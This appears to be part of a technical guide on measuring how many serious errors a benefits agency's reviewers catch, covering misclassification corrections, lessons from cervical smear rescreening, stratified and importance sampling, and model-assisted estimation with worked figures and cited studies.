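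A pilot of 200 randomly chosen cases would contain a serious error less than half the time, so the agency would have to add overturned decisions and successful appeals to learn whether its experts recognise errors. The errors in those cases are probably easier to recognise than the ones reviewers missed.

### How small mistakes distort the capture rate

Suppose that experts re-examine all 200,000 of the agency's decisions and recognise all 280 errors that reviewers caught, but misjudge some of the decisions that reviewers upheld.

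| Mistakes in the reference review | Apparent missed errors | Apparent capture rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 70% |
| Wrongly condemns 0.5% of sound upheld decisions | 1,099 | 20% |
| Overlooks 73% of missed errors | 32 | 90% |
| Both | 1,012 | 22% |

A false-condemnation rate of 0.5% lowers the apparent capture rate so much because it applies to 195,880 sound upheld decisions. The experts wrongly condemn 979 of these, eight times the number of real missed errors. To keep the apparent capture rate above 65%, they could wrongly condemn no more than about 1 sound decision in 6,400.

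Overlooking errors distorts the capture rate less, and would not distort it at all if the experts overlooked the same share of captured and missed errors. If they recognised only 27% of each, they would find 76 captured errors and 32 missed ones, which still gives 70%. But the missed errors are probably harder to see, since a reviewer has already failed to catch them. If the experts recognise a smaller share of these than of the captured errors, the estimated capture rate will be too high.

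### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Epidemiologists have the same difficulty when they use an imperfect test to find out how common a disease is. In 1978 Rogan and Gladen proposed a correction, which Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive from the two ways of getting a positive result. For the agency's upheld decisions, let:

- p be the true share that are missed errors
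- q be the share that experts call missed errors
- s be the share of real missed errors that experts recognise
- f be the share of sound decisions that experts wrongly condemn

Experts correctly condemn sp of the upheld decisions and wrongly condemn f(1 − p), so:

q = sp + f(1 − p)

Solving for p gives:

p = (q − f) / (s − f)

If experts recognise every missed error but wrongly condemn 0.5% of sound decisions, q is 1,099 / 196,000, or 0.561%. The formula gives p = 0.061%, which is the correct 120 missed errors. But the agency has to know f, and a small mistake about it changes the answer completely:

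| Assumed false-condemnation rate | Corrected missed errors | Corrected capture rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40% | 317 | 47% |
| 0.50% | 120 | 70% |
| 0.55% | 22 | 93% |
| 0.60% | −77 | Impossible |

When errors are rare, q and f are almost equal, so even a small inaccuracy in measuring either can be large relative to the difference between them. To estimate the number of missed errors to within 60 either way, the agency would have to measure f on about 204,000 decisions it knew to be sound, more than it makes in a year.

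Chance variation in the sample adds to the problem. A random sample of 1,960 upheld decisions would contain about 11 apparent errors, of which about one would be real. Even if the agency knew that f was exactly 0.5%, the sample would contain nine or fewer apparent errors about a third of the time, which would make the corrected number of missed errors negative.

Rogan and Gladen's formula for the variance of the estimate shows where the uncertainty comes from:

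variance = [q(1 − q)/n + s(1 − s)p²/m + f(1 − f)(1 − p)²/r] / (s − f)²

Here n is the number of cases in the study, m is the number of known errors used to measure the experts' accuracy, and r is the number of known sound cases used for the same purpose. As p approaches zero, the term for s disappears but the term for f remains.

Edwards and colleagues apply the correction to a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant women (5.3%) tested positive for HIV. An earlier study had used the same kind of test on 221 infected and 32 uninfected people, and one uninfected person had tested positive. The corrected prevalence was 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. About 80% of the variance came from having only 32 uninfected people in the earlier study. If two uninfected people had tested positive instead of one, the corrected prevalence would have been below zero.

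According to *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*, the confidence interval that Rogan and Gladen proposed is also unreliable because it uses a normal approximation.

In *From Alarms to Probabilities*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the experienced employee whose judgments they were correcting. The employee worked at a factory that makes refrigerator compressors, where software looks for faults in recordings of each compressor's vibrations. The employee checked a sample of the software's results and judged that 26 of 195 compressors that had passed (13.3%) needed repair or retesting, which implied that the software caught only about 15% of the faulty ones.

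The researchers then gave the employee 50 difficult recordings, half of them from compressors in which engineers had deliberately created faults. The employee could not decide on 10. Of the rest, the employee correctly judged 19 of 21 faulty compressors to be faulty, but also judged 11 of 19 sound ones to be faulty. That false-alarm rate of 58% could not apply to ordinary compressors, since the employee had judged only 13.3% of those that passed to be faulty. Feng and colleagues therefore assumed a false-alarm rate of 5% to 10% for ordinary compressors, and estimated that between 4% and 10% of those that passed were faulty. The test was good evidence that the employee rarely overlooked faults, but the estimate still varies more than twofold depending on the assumed false-alarm rate, which nobody had measured on ordinary compressors.

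### A second check on every apparent error

The agency can identify the sound decisions that experts mistook for serious errors, rather than estimate how many there are. Whenever the first expert finds a serious error, a panel of three other experts re-examines the case using stricter standards of evidence.

Having a panel check every apparent error costs little because apparent errors are uncommon. In a random sample of 40,300 cases, an expert who wrongly reports a serious error in 0.5% of cases without one would report about 282 serious errors, of which 81 would be real. If a panel review costs $1,200, three times as much as an ordinary reference review, checking all 282 would cost about $340,000, or 2% of the cost of the first reviews. The agency should mix in an equal number of cases that the first expert cleared, so that the panel can't assume every case is an apparent error. This would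 raise the cost to about $680,000.

The panel must also be very accurate. The first expert would wrongly count 979 of the year's decisions as missed errors. If the panel repeated 5% of these mistakes, 49 would remain, and the capture rate would appear to be 62%. A panel that relied on the same incomplete file would probably repeat many more, so the second check should include new fact-finding.

The panel has to check apparent errors among the overturned decisions as well as the cases in which the expert and the reviewer disagreed. Checking only the disagreements would save money, but it would correct decisions wrongly counted as missed errors and leave those wrongly counted as captured. If experts wrongly agreed that 5% of the 3,720 other overturned decisions had been serious errors, the number of captured errors would rise from 280 to 466, and the capture rate would appear to be 80%. Checking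 only disagreements resembles *discrepant analysis* in medicine, in which researchers verify a patient's condition only if two tests give different results. *Evaluation of Cervical Cytology* (McCrory, Matchar and Bastian, 1999) advises against it.

A second check doesn't catch errors that the first expert overlooked, because those cases never reach the panel. If the first expert overlooked 73% of the 120 missed errors, about 88 would remain among the upheld decisions that the expert had cleared, or about 1 in 2,200 of those decisions. On average, the panel would have to examine $2.7 million worth of cleared cases to find one. Removing only the false errors would leave an apparent capture rate of 90%, well above the true rate.

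### The history of rechecking cervical smears

Experts overlooked errors on this scale in cervical screening, where laboratories have long tried to measure how many abnormal slides they miss. A *cytotechnologist*, a technician trained to examine cells, searches each slide for changes that could lead to cancer, and a pathologist checks the slides that look abnormal. Usually nobody rechecks the others, which correspond to the agency's upheld decisions.

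Section 493.1274 of the US Code of Federal Regulations requires laboratories to have a supervisor or an experienced cytotechnologist re-examine at least 10% of the cases that cytotechnologists read as negative, before the patients receive their results. The laboratory must choose cases at random and include some from women at higher risk.

Published miss rates from this kind of review varied enormously. CDC's *Appendix A. False Negatives and False Negative Rates (FNRs)*, a review by the US public-health agency, found figures ranging from less than 1% to 93%. Laboratories differed in quality, but researchers had also measured different things. In the review's table of results, the studies by Yobs and colleagues, by Slagel and colleagues, and by Inhorn and Shalkham each contain a low figure and a much higher one:

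| Choice | Lower figure | Higher figure |
|---|---|---|
| Denominator (Yobs and colleagues) | 2.0% of slides first read as negative | 30% of all abnormal slides |
| Definition of abnormal (Slagel and colleagues) | 9.4% if only definite lesions count | 25.0% if ambiguous cells also count |
| Slides (Inhorn and Shalkham) | 0.7% of a random sample of negative slides | 13.6% of negative slides from the five years before a diagnosis of serious disease |

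The benefits agency could likewise report either that 0.06% of upheld decisions are serious errors or that reviewers miss 30% of serious errors.

CDC considered a rate accurate if the laboratory had rescreened a random sample of its slides. Random sampling would have solved the problem of which slides to choose, but the rescreener could still overlook abnormal cells.

Renshaw, Lezon and Wilbur (2001), in *The human false‐negative rate of rescreening Pap tests*, measured how often rescreening missed abnormal slides. They used a clinical trial of AutoPap, a machine that analyses slides and can select those that most need another look. The trial covered 25,124 slides and compared ordinary screening with manual rescreening and rescreening guided by AutoPap. When ambiguous cells were counted as abnormal, manual rescreening found 11 abnormal slides and missed 73%, more than three times the miss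 rate of the first screening. Rescreening guided by AutoPap found 80 and missed 34%.

These figures imply that manual rescreeners had about 41 abnormal slides to find and those guided by AutoPap had about 121. AutoPap therefore both selected more abnormal slides and reduced the share that people overlooked. Manual rescreening lowered the laboratory's miss rate by less than 1%, compared with 5.7% for AutoPap. Manual rescreening missed every definite lesion, although there were few to find. Renshaw and colleagues concluded that laboratories cannot use routine manual rescreening to calculate the miss rate of their first screening.

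When rescreeners miss abnormal slides, a laboratory can appear to perform much better than it does. According to *Surrogate indicators of sensitivity in gynecologic cytology* (Renshaw, Brimo and Auger, 2009), most US laboratories that used rescreening reported finding well over 95% of abnormal slides, while large blinded studies put the figure at about 80%. If a laboratory actually finds 80 of 100 abnormal slides and rescreening reveals 27% of the other 20, it will appear to have found 94%. The laboratory can't correct for this because its rescreeners see only slides first read as negative, with no known abnormal slides included to measure how many they miss.

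#### A recheck that measures its own misses

Renshaw, Brimo and Auger recommend *rapid prescreening*, in which one cytotechnologist looks at every slide briefly before another examines it fully. At a Montreal hospital, prescreeners spent 45 to 90 seconds on each of 51,792 slides. The second cytotechnologist did not know the prescreener's verdict, and a pathologist judged every slide that either of them had marked as abnormal. The prescreeners' miss rate was the share of abnormal slides found by the full screening that the prescreeners had overlooked.

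The researchers divided the apparent miss rate by the prescreeners' detection rate. If prescreeners find half of the abnormal slides, for example, each abnormal slide that they find but the full screener misses counts as two. After this correction, the laboratory's detection rate was 85% in the first eight months and 88% in the next eight. Rates for individual cytotechnologists ranged from 64% to 100%.

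The benefits agency could make a similar correction by sending the panel every overturned decision in its sample, including those that the first expert had judged sound. A sample of 40,300 cases would include about 806 overturned decisions, and having the panel review them would cost about $970,000. If the panel's verdicts showed that the first experts had recognised only 60% of the captured errors, the agency would divide the number of missed errors those experts had found by 0.6.

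The correction works fully only if missed errors are no harder to recognise than captured ones. If the experts recognised only 30% of the 120 missed errors, they would find 36, and the correction would raise this to 60. The estimated capture rate would then be 82%, closer to the true 70% than the uncorrected 89% but still too high.

#### What the 10% rule is still good for

British laboratories preferred to look quickly at every negative slide, and by 1999 all laboratories in Wales and 96% of those in England did so, according to *Technological advances*. In *Detection of false negative Pap smears by rapid reviewing*, Arbyn and Schenck pooled 14 studies and found that a quick look at all negative slides would reveal 4.7 times as many additional abnormal slides as a full re-examination of 10% of them. Reviewers who look quickly still miss some abnormal slides, and at least two Welsh laboratories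 tested for this by adding slides they knew were abnormal.

Defenders of the US rule value it more for managing staff than for measuring the laboratory's miss rate. McCrory and colleagues reported criticism that rescreening 10% of slides is an expensive and ineffective way to catch more abnormalities, but thought it might still be important for assessing and maintaining quality. *Informatics applied to cytology* describes how laboratories use the results to identify cytotechnologists who miss abnormalities or report too many, and to choose slides for teaching. The regulations also require laboratories to use the results when setting each person's workload limit, which they must reassess at least every six months.

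A laboratory can compare its staff even if rescreeners miss some errors, as long as they overlook about the same share of each person's misses. Someone who misses twice as many abnormal slides will still tend to have twice as many misses on record. But manual rescreening found only 11 abnormal slides in the whole AutoPap trial. With so few, a laboratory might notice a very poor cytotechnologist but could not reliably rank the rest.

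## Sampling more heavily where errors are likely

Of the 40,300 cases in the agency's random sample, about 39,500 are upheld decisions, and experts would find only about 24 missed errors among them. In the AutoPap trial, a machine selected suspicious slides, which gave rescreeners many more abnormal slides to find. The agency can similarly sample more heavily from upheld decisions that are likely to be wrong, as long as it corrects for the uneven sampling afterwards. It draws the cases after the reviewers have finished, so this doesn't change what they see.

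### The procedure

*Stratified sampling* means dividing the cases into strata and drawing a separate random sample from each. A capture-rate study can do this in six steps:

1. Separate the overturned decisions from the upheld ones. The agency's records already show which is which, and serious errors are 114 times more common among the overturned decisions.
2. Give every upheld decision a risk score. The score could come from a model trained on past errors, or from a simple rule that adds points for missing documents or an unusual income.
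3. Rank the upheld decisions by score and cut the ranking into strata, such as the riskiest 5% and the rest.
4. Have experts review a small pilot sample from every stratum, to estimate how common errors are in each.
5. Divide the remaining reviews among the strata by the formula below.
6. Apply the sampling weights, then divide the weighted number of captured errors by the weighted number of all serious errors.

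The experts should get the cases shuffled together and without scores, or they may look harder at the ones they know to be risky.

The formula for step 5 is *Neyman allocation*, after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, who published it in 1934. It makes the number of reviews in a stratum proportional to the stratum's size times its standard deviation:

nₕ = n × NₕSₕ / (N₁S₁ + N₂S₂ + …)

Here n is the total number of reviews, Nₕ is the number of cases in stratum h, and Sₕ is the standard deviation within that stratum. If a share pₕ of the stratum's cases are serious errors, Sₕ = √(pₕ(1 − pₕ)).

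Kumar and Raj (2016), in *Classifier Risk Estimation under Limited Labeling Resources*, use an extreme case to show why the standard deviation within each group matters. If a classifier got everything right in one group and everything wrong in another, one label from each group would be enough to calculate its accuracy exactly, because both groups would have a standard deviation of zero. A group that mixes right and wrong answers needs more labels.

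When errors are rare, Sₕ is almost equal to √pₕ. A stratum where errors are 100 times more common should therefore get 10 times the sampling rate.

The formula needs one adjustment for estimating the capture rate, because miscounting missed errors changes the rate more than miscounting captured ones. With 280 captured and 120 missed errors, overcounting missed errors by ten lowers the rate by 1.7 points, while overcounting captured errors by ten raises it by 0.7 points. The agency should therefore multiply NₕSₕ by the expected capture rate, 0.7, in strata of upheld decisions and by one minus that rate, 0.3, in strata of overturned decisions.

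### Why a bad risk score does not bias the estimate

Suppose the agency checks 1 in 3 of the riskiest 9,800 upheld decisions and 1 in 50 of the other 186,200. If the score works well, the riskiest group might contain 114 of the 120 missed errors. On average, the sample will then include 38 of these, each counted three times, and 0.12 of the other six, each counted 50 times. The estimate averages 38 × 3 + 0.12 × 50 = 120.

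If the score does not predict errors, the 5% of decisions scored as riskiest contain 5% of the missed errors, or 6, and the other 114 are in the low-risk group. On average, the sample will include 2 errors from the first group and 2.28 from the second, so the average estimate is again 2 × 3 + 2.28 × 50 = 120.

A bad score does make the estimate less precise. Its standard deviation is about 23 missed errors with the good score and about 75 with the worthless one, because each low-risk error that happens to enter the sample adds 50 to the count. (The capture rate itself still tends to come out somewhat too high when a study finds few missed errors, as Webber showed for document searches. Stratification reduces this bias only by making the count more precise.)

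Choi, Kuai and colleagues tested this in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), using scores they knew to be unreliable. They sorted language models' answers to exam questions into strata by each model's reported confidence. On one set of questions, average confidence exceeded accuracy by as much as 60 percentage points. But in thousands of simulated audits on another set, the estimates of GPT-5.5's accuracy averaged almost exactly the true 80.5%.

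*Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), an audit of medical AI, relied on the same property. The researchers had AI systems make decisions step by step through hospital and teaching cases. A language model judge rated every decision for potential harm, and the researchers used its ratings to sort 1,289 case histories into strata. They drew at least two histories from each stratum that had two or more, and gave extra weight to strata the judge had flagged when allocating the rest of the sample. Clinicians then rated every decision in the 300 sampled histories.

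The judge rated 50% of decisions potentially unsafe, compared with 23.5% for the clinicians. Chen and colleagues calculated their rates from the clinicians' ratings and the sampling weights, so the judge's overestimate could make these rates less precise but could not inflate them. Among hospital cases where the AI reached an acceptable final diagnosis, they estimated that 55% included a potentially unsafe decision (confidence interval 43% to 67%).

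This method requires every case to have a known, nonzero chance of selection. If the agency skipped the low-risk stratum, no weighting could account for the errors there.

### Four designs for the agency

The agency still wants to estimate its capture rate to within 10 points. With the best allocation, the number of reviews it needs is:

n = (1.96 / d)² × [(1 − c)N₁S₁ + c(N₂S₂ + N₃S₃ + …)]² / T²

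Here d is the margin, c is the capture rate and T is the total number of serious errors. Stratum 1 contains the overturned decisions, and the other strata contain the upheld ones.

If the agency only separates overturned from upheld decisions, N₁S₁ is 4,000 × √(0.07 × 0.93) = 1,021 and N₂S₂ is 196,000 × √(0.000612 × 0.999388) = 4,848. The bracket is 0.3 × 1,021 + 0.7 × 4,848 = 3,700, and dividing by 400 serious errors gives 9.25. The agency therefore needs 19.6² × 9.25², or about 32,900 reviews.

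This saves only 18% compared with a plain random sample, because most of the uncertainty comes from the missed errors and the design still draws about 30,100 cases at random from the upheld decisions. Checking all 4,000 overturned decisions, instead of the 2,700 that the formula recommends, would raise the total by about 400.

A risk score saves far more if it predicts missed errors well. The last two rows of the table assume that the riskiest 5% of upheld decisions contain 70% or 95% of the missed errors.

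| Design | Overturned | Riskiest 5% of upheld | Other upheld | Total reviews | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain random sample | 800 | 2,000 | 37,500 | 40,300 | $16 million |
| Overturned and upheld separated | 2,700 | 1,500 | 28,600 | 32,900 | $13 million |
| Score captures 70% of missed errors | 2,000 | 4,200 | 12,000 | 18,200 | $7 million |
| Score captures 95% of missed errors | 1,300 | 3,100 | 3,200 | 7,600 | $3 million |

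(Because of rounding, the parts do not always add up to the total.)

With the 70% score, 1 in 117 of the riskiest upheld decisions is a missed error, compared with 1 in 5,172 of the others. Even so, two-thirds of the reviews go to the low-risk stratum, because its 36 missed errors are spread over 186,200 decisions and each one experts find has a large weight.

An agency that overestimates its score will choose too small a sample and put too much of it in the riskiest stratum. Suppose it uses the last design, with 7,600 reviews:

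| Share of missed errors actually in the riskiest 5% | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| 95% | 10 points |
| 70% | 17 points |
| 40% | 23 points |
| 5% (worthless score) | 28 points |

A plain random sample of 7,600 cases would have a margin of error of about 23 points. The agency would therefore have gained no precision over a plain random sample by using a score that put 40% of missed errors in the top stratum, even though such a score is eight times better than chance.

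### When the low-risk sample contains no errors

The figure of 7,600 is also less reassuring than it looks. The last design puts about 3,200 reviews in a stratum of 186,200 decisions that contains only 6 missed errors. Those reviews have a 90% chance of including none of the 6.

In that case the usual formula estimates the standard deviation in the low-risk stratum as zero, as if the experts had proved that the stratum contained no errors. If the other two strata give the correct numbers, the agency will report a capture rate of 71%, plus or minus about 8 points.

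By the rule of three, however, the stratum could still contain up to about 176 missed errors even if the 3,200 sampled cases contain none. The capture rate could then be as low as 280 / (280 + 114 + 176), or 49%. This assumes the agency knows the exact number of errors in the other strata, so the true uncertainty is a little greater.

About one sample in ten will include a missed error from the low-risk stratum. That error has a weight of 59 and lowers the estimate from 71% to 62%. The formula's 10-point margin is an average over many possible studies, most of which would find no missed errors in the low-risk stratum and report too narrow an interval.

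If the expert wrongly marks one sound low-risk decision as an error, the agency will count it as 59 missed errors, just as it would a real one. Having a panel check every apparent error is therefore even more important in a stratified study than in a plain random one.

Auditors of Medicare, the US health insurance programme mainly for older people, also have trouble with confidence limits from stratified samples. They estimate how much the programme has overpaid a doctor or care company, and demand back an amount that should be below the true total 90% of the time. Edwards, Liu and Delage (2024), in *Model-based stratification of payment populations in Medicare integrity investigations*, simulated such audits on 104 sets of real payments. None of the ways they tested of dividing the payments into strata reached that 90% for more than about half of the sets.

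Errors were common in the Medicare audits, where reviewers judged more than 76% of the payments they examined to be at least partly wrong, so the agency can't assume its own intervals would fail as often. But the intervals in both settings rely on the normal approximation, which works poorly for small, lopsided samples.

Webber's beta-binomial intervals are safer, because they allow for some errors in the low-risk stratum even when the sample contains none.

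### Choosing the strata and the pilot sample

Most evidence on how to choose strata comes from problems where errors are much more common. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, studied what online platforms should report under an EU law that requires "indicators of the accuracy" of their automated moderation. They recommend recall, which here is the share of rule-breaking posts that the platform removes. Rule-breaking posts that stay up therefore correspond to errors that human reviewers miss.

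The researchers used 1.7 million comments from news sites that people had labelled as toxic or not, and built a crude filter that removed comments containing certain words. The filter caught about a third of the toxic comments, yet its accuracy was nearly 95% because most comments were not toxic. About 4.1% of the comments it left up were toxic.

Wei and colleagues then trained a language model on 100,000 other comments and used its scores to divide the remaining comments into strata. To estimate the 4.1% to within a fifth of its value, the best stratified designs needed up to half as many labels as a random sample, and the worst needed about as many.

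The researchers recommend putting an equal number of comments in each stratum, instead of dividing the range of scores into equal intervals, and using a pilot sample to estimate the standard deviations. If a stratum's pilot sample contains no toxic comments, its estimated standard deviation is zero and Neyman allocation assigns it no further reviews. To prevent this, they add one imaginary toxic comment and one imaginary harmless one to each stratum's pilot results.

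Using more strata would always have helped if the researchers had known each stratum's standard deviation. But they had to estimate it from a pilot sample in each stratum, and with too many strata the pilots used up labels that would have been more useful elsewhere. When toxic comments were rarer, adding strata did not help because each stratum had too few pilot comments for a good estimate.

In a second test, on six Reddit forums, stratification reduced the number of labels needed by 15% to 42%. The model that produced the scores had been trained to recognise personal attacks on a different forum, so the savings did not require a purpose-built score.

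By this standard, even the agency's 70% score is ambitious, since it saves 55% of the reviews. A good score can save more when errors are rarer, because it can then keep a larger share of the cases out of the risky stratum. But the agency would have to show that its own score was that good.

#### Why a pilot reveals less when errors are rare

The agency's missed errors are 67 times rarer than the toxic comments, so it can't simply copy these methods. For each Reddit forum, Wei and colleagues labelled 50 pilot comments in each of eight equal strata. If the agency did the same with its upheld decisions, its 400 pilot reviews would have only about a 22% chance of including a missed error. If they included none, the imaginary cases would give every stratum the same standard deviation. Neyman allocation would then sample every upheld stratum at the same rate, and the agency would gain almost nothing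 from its score.

Strata of equal size are also a poor choice. With eight of them, the riskiest would contain 12.5% of upheld decisions, mixing the most suspicious 5% with many ordinary cases.

A larger pilot would help only with the risky stratum. If the agency reviewed 1,000 of the riskiest 5% and 1,000 of the rest, and the score worked as in the 70% design, experts would find about nine missed errors in the risky stratum but would have an 82% chance of finding none in the other. The agency would learn that the score identifies some missed errors, but not how many fall outside the riskiest 5%.

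Kumar and Raj describe the general problem of choosing a pilot's size. A small pilot can give poor estimates of the standard deviations and lead to a bad allocation, while a large one uses most of the budget before the allocation can help. The pilot reviews still count towards the final estimate, but they may be in the wrong strata.

Other researchers avoid a single large pilot by using the results so far to choose where to sample next. One method in Yu, Zhai and Sra (2019), *Near Optimal Stratified Sampling*, starts with two cases from each stratum. It then draws each new case from the stratum where it should most reduce the variance of the overall estimate. The reduction is proportional to Nₕ²Sₕ² / (nₕ(nₕ + 1)), where nₕ is the number of cases already drawn from the stratum. For a stratum with few cases so far, the method uses a deliberately high guess for the stratum's variance, so that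 it doesn't stop sampling there because the first few cases contain no errors. *TS-Neyman* (2026) does something similar by drawing a random value for each stratum's standard deviation from the range consistent with the data.

Without good information about the standard deviations, the agency should sample every stratum of upheld decisions at about the same rate, rather than review the same number from each. Choi and colleagues compared these options for GPT-5.5 with 200 labels. Sampling at the same rate gave a typical error of 2.5 percentage points, almost as low as Neyman allocation with the true standard deviations. Taking equal numbers gave 4.6 points, while a plain random sample would give about 2.8. The model had reported similar confidence for most of its answers, so taking equal numbers used many labels on strata with few answers.

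*Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) found that using scores to decide where people should check more can help or harm. It helps when the scores correctly indicate where people's judgments vary. In one system it examined, people's judgments did not vary at all within the five lowest-scoring strata, so moving reviews away from those strata did not make the estimate less precise. The agency can't assume that reviewers' judgments of its low-risk decisions are also uniform.

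### A study that sampled by flag and still found too few errors

Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) had these difficulties with much more common errors in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*. They built AI scanners to read records of AI systems taking standard tests and look for flaws in the tests, such as broken software or an answer left where the system could find it. They wanted to know what share of the flaws each scanner detected.

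The researchers calculated that they needed about 100 transcripts with human-verified flaws. If 10% of transcripts contained a flaw, people would have to read about 1,000 randomly chosen ones to find that many. The researchers therefore grouped the transcripts by test and by whether a scanner had flagged them. They aimed to check 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts from each test, and used sampling weights to correct for having chosen flagged transcripts more often.

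They still struggled to reach 100, and their estimates were imprecise. People checked 167 of 895 transcripts for software failures. One scanner appeared to detect 74% of the failures, but the confidence interval ran from 42% to 100%.

Sampling flagged transcripts more heavily helped less than it might have because many flags were wrong. The published figures imply that only about one in six of this scanner's software-failure flags was correct. The people checking the transcripts could see the scanners' output, which may have made them more likely to agree with it.

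A scanner's flag corresponds to a reviewer's overturning a decision, because each is the judgment being tested. Mohl and colleagues therefore used something close to the agency's second design, which separates overturned from upheld decisions but has no score to guide the search among the upheld ones. A flaw in an unflagged transcript was as hard to find as a missed error is for the agency, and could change the result just as much.

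### Giving each case its own chance of selection

Within a stratum, every case has the same chance of selection, even if some look much riskier than others. *Importance sampling* instead calculates each case's chance of selection from its score and gives the case a corresponding sampling weight.

Poms, Sarukkai and colleagues (2021), in *Low-Shot Validation*, used this method to evaluate software that recognises rare kinds of objects in images, where at most 1 image in 1,000 shows the object. The method works in rounds:

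1. Use the software's scores to make a first guess at how likely each image is to show the object.
2. Calculate each image's chance of selection, draw ten images and have a person label them.
3. Use the labels to improve the estimated probabilities, and recalculate the chances of selection.
4. Draw a batch twice as large, and repeat until the labels run out.

The chance of selecting an image that the software has rejected is proportional to the square root of the probability that the image shows the object. Neyman allocation follows the same rule when errors are rare. Poms and colleagues needed up to ten times fewer labels than competing methods to get equally accurate estimates.

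Part of the saving came from sampling only the images with the highest scores, although the researchers widened the range in each round. The agency should not copy this shortcut. The researchers acknowledge that it can miss objects that the software overlooked, but they accept the resulting bias because, with fewer than 300 labels, random variation was a much larger source of error.

The agency mainly needs to count the overlooked cases. It could check only the overturned decisions and the riskiest 5% of upheld ones. If that riskiest group contained 70% of missed errors, the agency's estimate would approach 280 / (280 + 84), or 77%, and reviewing more cases from the same groups would not correct it. If the riskiest group contained 95% of missed errors, the estimate would approach 71%, close to the true share, and the agency would need only about 2,700 reviews. But the agency could not tell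 from its results which situation it was in.

Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, uses a version of importance sampling that leaves nothing out. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how the company estimates each day what share of views go to content that breaks its rules. An item's chance of selection is proportional to:

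number of views × (risk score + ε)

The small constant ε gives even the lowest-scoring items a chance of selection. New items without a score can get the day's median score, so they can be selected too. The risk score affects only which items the company checks, not the verdict on them. If the score becomes less accurate, the confidence interval widens.

Pinterest can also raise the risk score to a higher power, which makes the sampling favour risky items more strongly. This finds more violations, but makes the weights more uneven. Dobi and colleagues track the damage with the *effective sample size*, the number of equally weighted cases that would give about the same precision:

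effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

For example, nine cases with a weight of 3 and one with a weight of 59 have an effective sample size of only about 2. The researchers advise using the lowest power that finds enough violations.

### Errors with low risk scores

The easiest risk score to obtain is the algorithm's own confidence in its decisions, which may be the only score available for software bought from a supplier. Kumar and Raj see an advantage in such scores, because an evaluator can use them without access to the private data behind them. But wrong decisions made with high confidence will be in the low-risk stratum. Choi and colleagues likewise warn that checking mostly low-confidence answers can leave confident mistakes underrepresented.

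A separate model has the same problem if it uses the same information. A model trained on the agency's files may give a low score to a claim with a missing doctor's letter because, without the letter, the claim looks like an obvious refusal, as it did to the reviewer.

The agency could test its score on the 280 errors that reviewers caught, but the result would probably be too optimistic. For example, the score might put 95% of the caught errors in its top 5% but only 40% of the missed ones. The agency would then plan for a margin of 10 points but get a margin of 23 points.

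In part of the audit by Chen and colleagues, a score also decided which errors could enter the study. Besides rating decisions, the researchers tested whether feedback could help an AI system recover after its first error. The feedback went to the AI, so this did not test whether human reviewers catch errors. The language model acting as judge identified 508 first errors. The researchers grouped them by AI system and by whether the judge had labeled the error potentially unsafe, and clinicians examined a sample of 150.

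A detailed correction resolved 74% of the errors, compared with 25% for a bare instruction to reconsider. But new, potentially unsafe problems followed 30% of the detailed corrections and 20% of the bare instructions. The sampling weights made these figures representative of the 508 errors, but not of errors that the judge had overlooked, which had no chance of selection.

#### Adding a second source

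The agency can rely less on a single risk score by also using information that the algorithm and the reviewer did not have, such as complaints, appeals and later corrections to a claimant's records. It could put upheld decisions with any of these warning signs in a separate stratum, even if their risk scores were low.

Suppose the riskiest 5% of upheld decisions contain 70% of the missed errors, which leaves 36 in the low-risk stratum. Suppose also that claimants complained about or appealed 2,000 of the low-risk decisions, and that these include 18 of the 36 missed errors. If the agency makes these 2,000 decisions a separate stratum and reviews about 740 of them, it needs about 13,200 reviews in total instead of 18,200.

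The agency uses appeals only to form strata and also samples decisions that nobody appealed, so it doesn't matter that only some claimants appeal. The agency has to wait until most appeals have arrived, then settle the strata before experts start their reviews.

Complaints cannot replace the sample. At Pinterest, the share of views that went to rule-breaking content correlated only weakly with the number of user reports the company had confirmed.

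#### Setting a minimum sampling rate

A second source will still miss some errors, including those the claimants never noticed. The agency can limit the effect on its estimate by setting a minimum sampling rate for every stratum, even where Neyman allocation gives a lower one.

The agency can use the rule of three to choose the sampling rate. If it samples a stratum at rate f and finds no errors, the stratum could still contain about 3 / f errors, whatever its size. That is about 300 errors at a rate of 1 in 100, and about 75 at 1 in 25. The design with 7,600 reviews samples the low-risk stratum at only 1 in 59, so 176 missed errors could remain there.

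To be able to rule out a capture rate below 60%, the agency can allow for at most about 73 hidden errors, so it has to sample 4.1% of the low-risk stratum. This takes about 7,700 low-risk reviews instead of 3,200, and raises the total to about 12,100 reviews, which together cost $4.8 million. If the stratum contains only six missed errors, the larger sample has a 78% chance of containing none of them.

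If experts find several errors in the low-risk stratum, the score predicts errors less well than the agency assumed. The estimate will still be valid, but the agency will need more low-risk reviews to get the precision it planned for.

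## Using automated judgments to need fewer expert reviews

The risk score so far only determines which cases the experts check. A language model or other classifier can also contribute to the estimate. The model classifies each upheld decision for much less than the $400 cost of a reference review, and experts judge a random sample. The agency then uses the experts' verdicts to correct the average of the model's classifications. Survey statisticians call this *model-assisted estimation*, and a recent version for machine-learning models is called *prediction-powered inference*.

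### How experts correct the model

Let f be the model's judgment of a case (1 for a serious error, 0 otherwise), y the expert's judgment, w the sampling weight and N the number of upheld decisions. Then:

estimated share of missed errors = (sum of f over all N cases) / N + (sum of w(y − f) over the sampled cases) / N

Suppose the agency's model flags 1,960 (1%) of the 196,000 upheld decisions, including 60 of the 120 missed errors. The other 1,900 flags are wrong, and 60 missed errors go unflagged. The difference y − f is −1 for each wrong flag, +1 for each unflagged error and 0 for every other case. These differences add up to −1,840 over all upheld decisions, and a weighted random sample gives the same total on average. The estimate therefore averages 1,960 − 1,840 = 120.

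Even a useless model would give the same average estimate. If it flagged 1,960 decisions at random, the differences would still add up to −1,840, because their total is always the number of real errors minus the number of flags. The model's mistakes affect only how much the estimate varies from one sample to the next.

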